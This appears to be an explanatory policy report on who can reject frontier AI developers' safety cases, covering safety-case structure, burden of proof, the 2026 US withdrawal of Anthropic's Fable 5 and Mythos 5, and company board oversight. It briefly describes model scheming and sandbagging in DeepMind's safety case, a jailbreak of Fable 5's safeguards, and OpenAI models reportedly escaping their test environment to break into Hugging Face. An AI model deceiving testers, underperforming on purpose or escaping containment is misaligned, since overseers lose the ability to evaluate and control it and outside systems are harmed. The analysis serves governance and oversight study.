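# Who should have the authority to reject a frontier AI developer's safety case

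## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to reject one?

A safety case is a reasoned argument, together with the evidence behind it, that people can use a particular system safely enough for a particular purpose. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers now write safety cases for aircraft, railways, cars and tall buildings. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have recently begun to use the method too. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has published a safety case, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes related documents under other names.

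A safety case constrains a company only if someone can reject it. That might be the company's own board, a regulator that can order a stop, a licensing body whose permission the company needs first, or a private certifier like those that assess medical devices in Europe.

Much of the work on AI safety cases takes its definition from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which compares the method with a rulebook listing the tests and safeguards a regulator wants. Such rules are hard to write because nobody yet knows which precise measures make a frontier model safe, and developers know far more about their models than officials do. Rules also go out of date. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods and holds it responsible for the result. Buhl and colleagues thought the extra cost was bearable because there are few frontier developers and they are rich.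 Reviewers must use judgement rather than a checklist, so it matters who they are. Buhl and colleagues also conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners think they do.

### The four parts, and how each can go wrong

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch one for a model of about 2024.

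The scope is what the case covers. In the sketch, this is a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use, with a second AI system flagging suspected misuse to staff. The scope also includes an expiry condition. The developer allows a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training, and must write a new case once the model uses up that margin.

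The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a probability below 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. Observation alone could not verify that figure in practice. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, it would take about 30 million model-years without such an event to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly rate is below the threshold. The argument therefore connects the tests a developer can run to the objective by breaking the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports these smaller claims and includes test results, reports from outside experts who tried to break the safeguards, and forecasts of how capabilities will grow.

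In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to sell access to Model A to anyone who opens an account. The scope is Model A on the company's own servers, behind its usual filters, for one year, and the objective is the one above. The argument starts with an expert panel's finding that the model could plausibly cause a thousand deaths in only one way, by helping an amateur make a pathogen. Amateurs get stuck on laboratory troubleshooting, and the panel judged that a model that solved fewer than half of a set of hard troubleshooting problems would not help them enough to matter. Model A solves 31 per cent. The evidence is the panel's report and the model's results on 200 problems.

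The threshold may be wrong. A patient amateur can ask the same question ten times and compare the answers, so a model that is right one time in three may be accurate enough to help them. Model A would then be dangerous even though its test result was genuine. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic version of this problem in a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, but it had not defined severe harm. In other work the company had called that a question for society. The reviewers replied that the developer has to name a scale until society settles the question. For their own purposes, they chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of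 casualties from a single incident.

The evidence may be weak. The testers may have run Model A without the web search and software tools that customers will have, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the Gemini case, Barrett and colleagues thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on the tasks set for it. They thought the tests only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use, which is the claim the release decision depends on.

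A safety case may also fail because its argument doesn't support its conclusion. Everything the developer says about pathogens can be true even if the panel never considered attacks on power grids. Google DeepMind's case assumed that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and some awareness of its own situation to do severe harm. Barrett and colleagues responded with two accidents that involved no concealment. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, but the CrowdStrike crash supports their objection because one accepted change on a privileged system was enough to cause severe harm.

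These faults call for different kinds of judges. An engineer can say whether a test lacked the right tools or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. How much risk of a thousand deaths people should tolerate is a political question that expertise does not settle. Buhl and colleagues note that when safety cases are used in regulation, the regulator typically sets the objective. When the developer sets it, the reviewer must also assess that choice.

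### Writing, reviewing and deciding

The developer writes a safety case, a reviewer examines it and reports, and a decision-maker accepts or rejects it. One body can do more than one of these jobs, as in nuclear licensing, where the regulator both reviews and decides. Buhl and colleagues also describe a much weaker arrangement in which the developer must send its case to a regulator that has no power to restrict anything. This informs officials but leaves the decision to the company.

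Companies also divide these jobs internally. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft an assessment of the company's models, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Going ahead requires their explicit approval if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. In some circumstances, outside reviewers receive the full text of the assessment and publish their criticism, but they cannot block the decision.

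Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), certain deployments wait until "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not specify which body that is. In a separate report, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases.

In its policy, Anthropic also proposes that, across the industry, third parties should ideally determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. Anthropic has an interest in this proposal, since such a rule would bind its competitors as well as itself. The proposal is still notable because Anthropic currently makes these decisions about its own models.

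### Documents that resemble a safety case

Developers publish several kinds of safety document, and only some of them contain an argument that anyone could reject.

| Document | What it covers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One system in one stated context | Arguing that the system is safe enough there |
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | Setting the company's standing policy on severe risks |
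| System card | One model, usually at release | Reporting capabilities, test results and safeguards |
| Risk report (Anthropic) | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones, every three to six months | Assessing overall risk and whether the benefits justify it |

A developer's safety framework can provide the basic structure of a safety case. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what these frameworks share: capability thresholds, safeguards that apply when a model approaches them, and conditions for halting. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the model complied with the framework and also explain why complying keeps the risk acceptable.

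The risk report is the hardest to classify. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required something closer to a safety case. Once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them. A February 2026 rewrite introduced risk reports, which may conclude that a model poses significant risk and argue that the benefits outweigh it. A reader can accept every fact in such a report and still reject it because they don't think the benefits justify the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre where Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

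### What a rejection can look like

Besides refusing a safety case outright, a decision-maker can return it, asking the developer of Model A to repeat its tests with web search switched on. Barrett and colleagues wrote that with closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could similarly have rejected the Gemini case quickly, on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing analysis before spending more time. A decision-maker can also accept the case with conditions, which in practice means narrowing its scope, say from everyone with an account to a few hundred vetted laboratories. It can also withdraw an earlier acceptance, for instance after somebody publishes a reliable way to bypass Model A's filters.

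Companies already take milder steps of this sort voluntarily. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first and paused some training and releases.

A rejection can take effect at four points in a model's life, the earliest being training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described a delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of the company's next model, to allow time to improve security and alignment. A safety case at this stage has to rely on forecasts because there is no finished model to test.

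The next point is internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model. This matters because a capable model can write the company's code and help build its successor before any customer sees it. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments for models that are advanced at AI research. The third point is release, which is the one most people have in mind. The last is continued use. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but withdrawing acceptance achieves little once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download, because it cannot recall them.

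Google's current framework sets different requirements for further development, internal use and external release. For the risk that people misuse a model, Google requires a finding that its deployment safeguards are adequate before external release, but not before internal use. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires this finding before high-risk internal uses. Neither case requires the finding for further development, although Google does assess at that stage whether the weights are secure enough against theft.

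### Burden of proof and default

The designs for outside authority differ most on two points. One is the burden of proof, meaning whether the developer must show that the model is safe or the objector must show that it is dangerous. For Buhl and colleagues, the safety case method itself settles this, because a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. *Safety Cases Explained* contrasts this with ordinary testing, where the question is whether the developer found problems rather than whether it can prove safety. The contrast is right, though "prove" is too strong, since evidence about a complex system rarely gives certainty.

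Suppose a reviewer cannot tell whether Model A's 31 per cent reflects real inability or missing tools. If the developer bears the burden of proof, that doubt is enough to reject the case. If a regulator bears it, somebody must first rerun the test with the tools and get a worse result. Before release only the developer has the model, so the regulator would need the developer's help to justify rejecting the case.

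Powers to reject a safety case also differ in their default, which is what happens if nobody decides. An agency might have three safety cases to review and only enough staff for one. Under licensing, which forbids an activity until a public body permits it, the other two models wait and their developers lose money. If the agency can only issue a stop order against an activity the law otherwise allows, those two models go on sale and the public bears whatever risk they pose.

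The burden of proof and the default outcome if the agency does not act are often linked, but a legislature can set them separately. It could require the developer to demonstrate safety and also treat thirty days without a response from the agency as consent. The strict burden would then protect people only if the agency finished its review in time. The legislature could also hold every release for thirty days and still require the agency to prove danger before blocking one.

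Company policies have defaults as well. When a Google model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, the release waits for approval. When Google's own assessment finds that the model has reached none of its thresholds, the framework treats the risk as acceptable and requires no safety case, so whoever runs that assessment decides whether there will be a safety case to reject. Anthropic's risk reports mostly cover models already in public use, so a reviewer who found a report unconvincing would usually be arguing for withdrawing a model. The company asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report but does not promise to wait for their comments. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the Gemini safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only a piece of research.

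### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think AI safety cases have moved away from the practice their advocates say they follow. Those advocates justify the method by its use in nuclear power and aviation. The York researchers argue that if the AI version leaves out the techniques those industries rely on, advocates can no longer cite the industries' record to support it.

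Their main complaint is that most of the AI literature starts the safety case too late, with a finished model, and argues from tests that the developer may deploy it. In safety engineering, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is decommissioned. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, they write, and testing is one step among many. They also found gaps in the reasoning. In one published template for cyber risk, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument a reviewer could inspect for why that evidence suffices. The danger is what safety engineers call paper safety, a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already believes.

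The criticism is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to start the case while planning a training run and to keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss this. The critique is also based on a reading of the literature, with no data showing that cases begun earlier catch more faults. It seems more accurate about current practice. Google's framework calls for a safety case only once a model has reached a critical capability level, and Barrett and colleagues found no published hazard analysis or description of the wider system behind the Gemini case.

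The timing of the review limits what any decision-maker can do. Someone who first sees the safety case when the model is finished can delay or narrow the release. By then the developer has chosen the training data and spent the money, so demanding a different design means starting again.

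## Who can stop a frontier model today, and has anyone done it?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get a safety case accepted before releasing a frontier model. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts. In the clearest case of a government overruling a frontier developer, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June 2026. The government had no AI statute for this purpose and used export-control law.

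### What the laws allow

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a developer owes | Can anyone refuse the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, notice of serious incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same disclosure | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, audits a year later | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | No |
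| EU AI Act | Model rules enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Documents, and risk reduction for the most advanced models | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| United Kingdom | No dedicated statute | Nothing beyond voluntary agreements | No |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Security assessment and registration of public services | Yes, before public launch, mainly over content |

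California's law is the template for the other two states. California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework can therefore comply by following it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work. One of the paper's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

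According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the three state laws are very similar apart from the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard because frontier developers operate in all three states.

The Illinois audit looks most like an outside review of a safety case, but it checks only whether a developer has complied with the law. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to carry out the audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor could find that the developer of Model A, the hypothetical model from the previous section, ran every test it had promised, without judging whether the model's score of 31 per cent makes it safe enough to sell. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties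 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). A yearly audit will also often come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

The EU has gone further. Its obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya 高雅, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to do so, require corrective measures, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's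 *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

If the Commission rejects a developer's account of how it controls such a risk, officials can demand better safeguards or take the model off the market. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents. Regnier's statement was a warning, and he announced no order.

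The Commission also has to learn that something has gone wrong. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and it helped test Fable 5 before Anthropic released it. The institute can report a problem to the company and to ministers but has no statutory power to stop a model's release.

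China comes closest to requiring permission. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, so officials can delay a launch by withholding registration. The assessment mostly concerns prohibited content and training data. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, including models it deploys only internally.

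### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government began 2026 opposed to regulating frontier models. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected partners. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end when the model goes to those partners, which officials may help choose. That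 is earlier than the public release described in several summaries, including the one by S&P Global (2026).

The order gives nobody the power to block a model's release. It expressly rules out using its framework provisions to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the White House AI adviser David Sacks secured that limit because he thought licensing would let the biggest labs capture their regulator. Government testers who find a serious flaw can urge the company to delay release, but the order itself does not let them require a delay. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

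The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the framework could miss a dangerous model: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. The order's benchmark also measures cyber capabilities, so a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

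Agencies finished the framework around the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

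There are good reasons to classify the tests, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass or fail them, and an attacker could learn what to look for. Those reasons apply less to the review procedure, because publishing how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how to appeal it would help an attacker very little.

The administration continued to favour cooperation. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Commerce Department had already shown what it could do when cooperation failed.

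### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable 5 had many of the parts of a safety case, though the company did not call it one. Anthropic aimed to keep the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. It argued that several layers of defence would ensure that any jailbreak, a technique for bypassing the safeguards, would either have a narrow effect or take substantial resources to find. Monitoring would catch those that got through. As evidence, it cited thousands of hours of attempted attacks by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms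 and its own staff. None of these testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody probably would eventually.

The challenge came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that the safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

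Accounts of the government's role before the order differ. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). If officials approved the release and then changed their minds after seeing Amazon's findings, the order withdrew an earlier acceptance.

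Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign national to use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

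Officials said they had tried to persuade the company before issuing the order. One told Politico that it was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Acting within hours may be reasonable during an attack, but it leaves little time to settle a technical disagreement about whether a safeguard has failed.

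Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company accepted that somebody had bypassed a safeguard but denied that this refuted its argument, which had never depended on perfect resistance. It thought a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic still wanted a statute to provide for government vetoes, with a fair process and technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal two days before the order, calling for mandatory third-party testing.

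More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in later tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5. Attackers could therefore have got that particular help from other models on the night of the order.

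These results weaken the case for the recall but don't quite settle it. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered the examples in Amazon's report. The government might reasonably have worried about what the same technique would produce with a few more weeks of effort. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of the model's exceptional abilities. It also said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

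Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign staff, reserving the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

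Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

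### What officials told Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

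Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it, according to S&P Global. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a letter imposing a new licence requirement on one company does not need their approval. The government can therefore forbid an export with less internal checking than it needs to permit one.

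Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI.

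His answer makes the missing evaluation more important. If CAISI had concluded before the order that Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, its later praise for the old safeguards is hard to explain. If it had not, it is unclear whose technical judgement Lutnick relied on. The Atlantic Council article proposes that BIS should restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, which would at least show who had assessed the model and what they had concluded.

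### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

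Lutnick's formal reason differed from the one Anthropic had heard about. iTnews reports that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. This matched one of the rules he cited, which restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in a defined set of countries. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he applied the rule to all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. A jailbreak might have made it more dangerous for those military users to obtain the models, but it does not explain why a Canadian law firm needed a licence.

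The larger dispute is whether a user of a hosted model receives an export. The user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay where they are. U.S. rules treat releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

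Commerce could reply that a model's answers leak the technology. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. People can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the rules do not treat releasing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

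Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought export law could plausibly cover particular outputs if they contained information needed to develop controlled cyber weapons. On that theory, a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not block those outputs, which was the fact in dispute. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought existing law had a gap. Commerce's authority looks strongest over foreign employees who handle the weights and much weaker over ordinary customers.

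A court might never decide this question, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets judges ask whether an agency followed proper procedure and acted reasonably. A challenger can still argue that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that standard is hard to meet. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that had used such an argument to try to get off an export blacklist.

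On 23 June, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the Anthropic order. It argues that using a model does not release the technology behind it. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may find the case moot. Anthropic was losing customers every day and understandably negotiated instead of suing, but this meant that the party best placed to test the order in court left its legality unsettled.

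### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

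OpenAI agreed to the delay, so this was not a legal rejection. The company also faced no public export-control order. But it was negotiating two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's flagship product, and it told the public that such reviews were not sustainable. When a member of Congress later asked how the government could get the next company to volunteer, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

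For twelve days, therefore, OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 but was waiting for official approval. That is a short delay compared with most licensing systems. It remains unknown what evidence OpenAI supplied during that time, or what officials would have accepted as sufficient.

### Emergency act or licensing without standards?

The case for the government starts with what officials knew on 12 June. A credible company with a strong commercial interest in Anthropic's success had reported a way to bypass the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. If the danger was real, waiting for a hearing would have given attackers time to act before those defences were ready. No other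 American statute gave officials an obvious way to act that evening.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects to a president deciding in secret, without authority from Congress, which models companies may release, when and to whom. It warns that officials could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. No published rule would prevent these abuses, though they are hypothetical.

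Anthropic's history with the administration makes the suspicion of retaliation harder to dismiss. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. None of this proves retaliation. Amazon's finding was real, and the administration also pressured the developer of GPT-5.6, with which it had better relations.

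The order was also poorly matched to the emergency the government described. It restricted foreign nationals, so an American criminal could still have used Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were foreign. Because it couldn't, the order led to a general shutdown. The order also cut off foreign partners who were using the models for defence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, and that restrictions on foreign access also apply to other countries' AI safety institutes. An order to suspend Fable 5 for every user until Anthropic fixed the bypass would have matched the stated danger better, but no statute provided for one.

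On the public evidence, the trigger looks too weak to justify a worldwide recall, since much less capable models could do the same things. Officials may have had classified evidence that a recall was justified. The complaint about standards does not depend on whether they did. Withholding the details of a working jailbreak can keep it from attackers, but Anthropic already had the model and needed those details to fix it.

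Anthropic and OpenAI both ended up waiting for an official's consent, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to them. But an applicant for an ordinary licence normally knows what it must prove and can expect reasons if it fails. In June 2026 the developers learned that the government could refuse consent, but not what argument would have persuaded it to agree.

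## Can a developer's own board be relied on to say no?

Governments have no say in the release of most frontier models, so only the developer's own executives and directors can reject the safety case. OpenAI has the strongest arrangement on paper, a board committee that can halt a release. But no board or board committee at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known to have blocked a model that management wanted to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed work several times in 2026, and as far as outsiders can tell, executives made those decisions.

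### Who signs off a model

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the assessment | Staff | In-house experts | Google DeepMind |
| Reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, usually with some outside experts | Launch Review forum |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Role of the board | May reverse a decision | Normally told afterwards, must approve in some cases | Not published |

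At OpenAI, staff test a model and write up what it can do. If it has crossed one of the danger thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they also write a safeguards report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. Executives can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Executives appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms.

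Several of the people who ran this system have left. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group in 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she and the head of safety systems had left by August 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated news summary, adds that the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups.

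OpenAI has a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. Under this framework, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee severe risks for EU purposes. The framework does not explain how they could hold back a model that the American parent wanted to release.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether a model goes ahead, interprets the company's scaling policy, receives complaints about violations and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy. The policy's governance section has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 and planned for its trustees, who would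 have no financial stake in the company, to eventually choose a majority of the directors. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Google discloses the least. Besides the Launch Review forum, Google has an AGI Futures Council that includes senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet, but it has not said whether the council can block anything. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section thin and notes how much it relies on internal judgement.

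### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charitable assets in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, summarises the main safeguards. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In safety and security decisions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can require the company to reduce a risk. OpenAI (2025) had already said that the committee could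 delay a release until the company resolved the committee's safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general described a broader power, under which the committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

That power lets OpenAI's committee reject the reasoning in a safety case as well as the test results. In the earlier example, Model A passed because it solved fewer than half of a set of laboratory problems. The committee could still refuse such a model if it thought the threshold was wrong.

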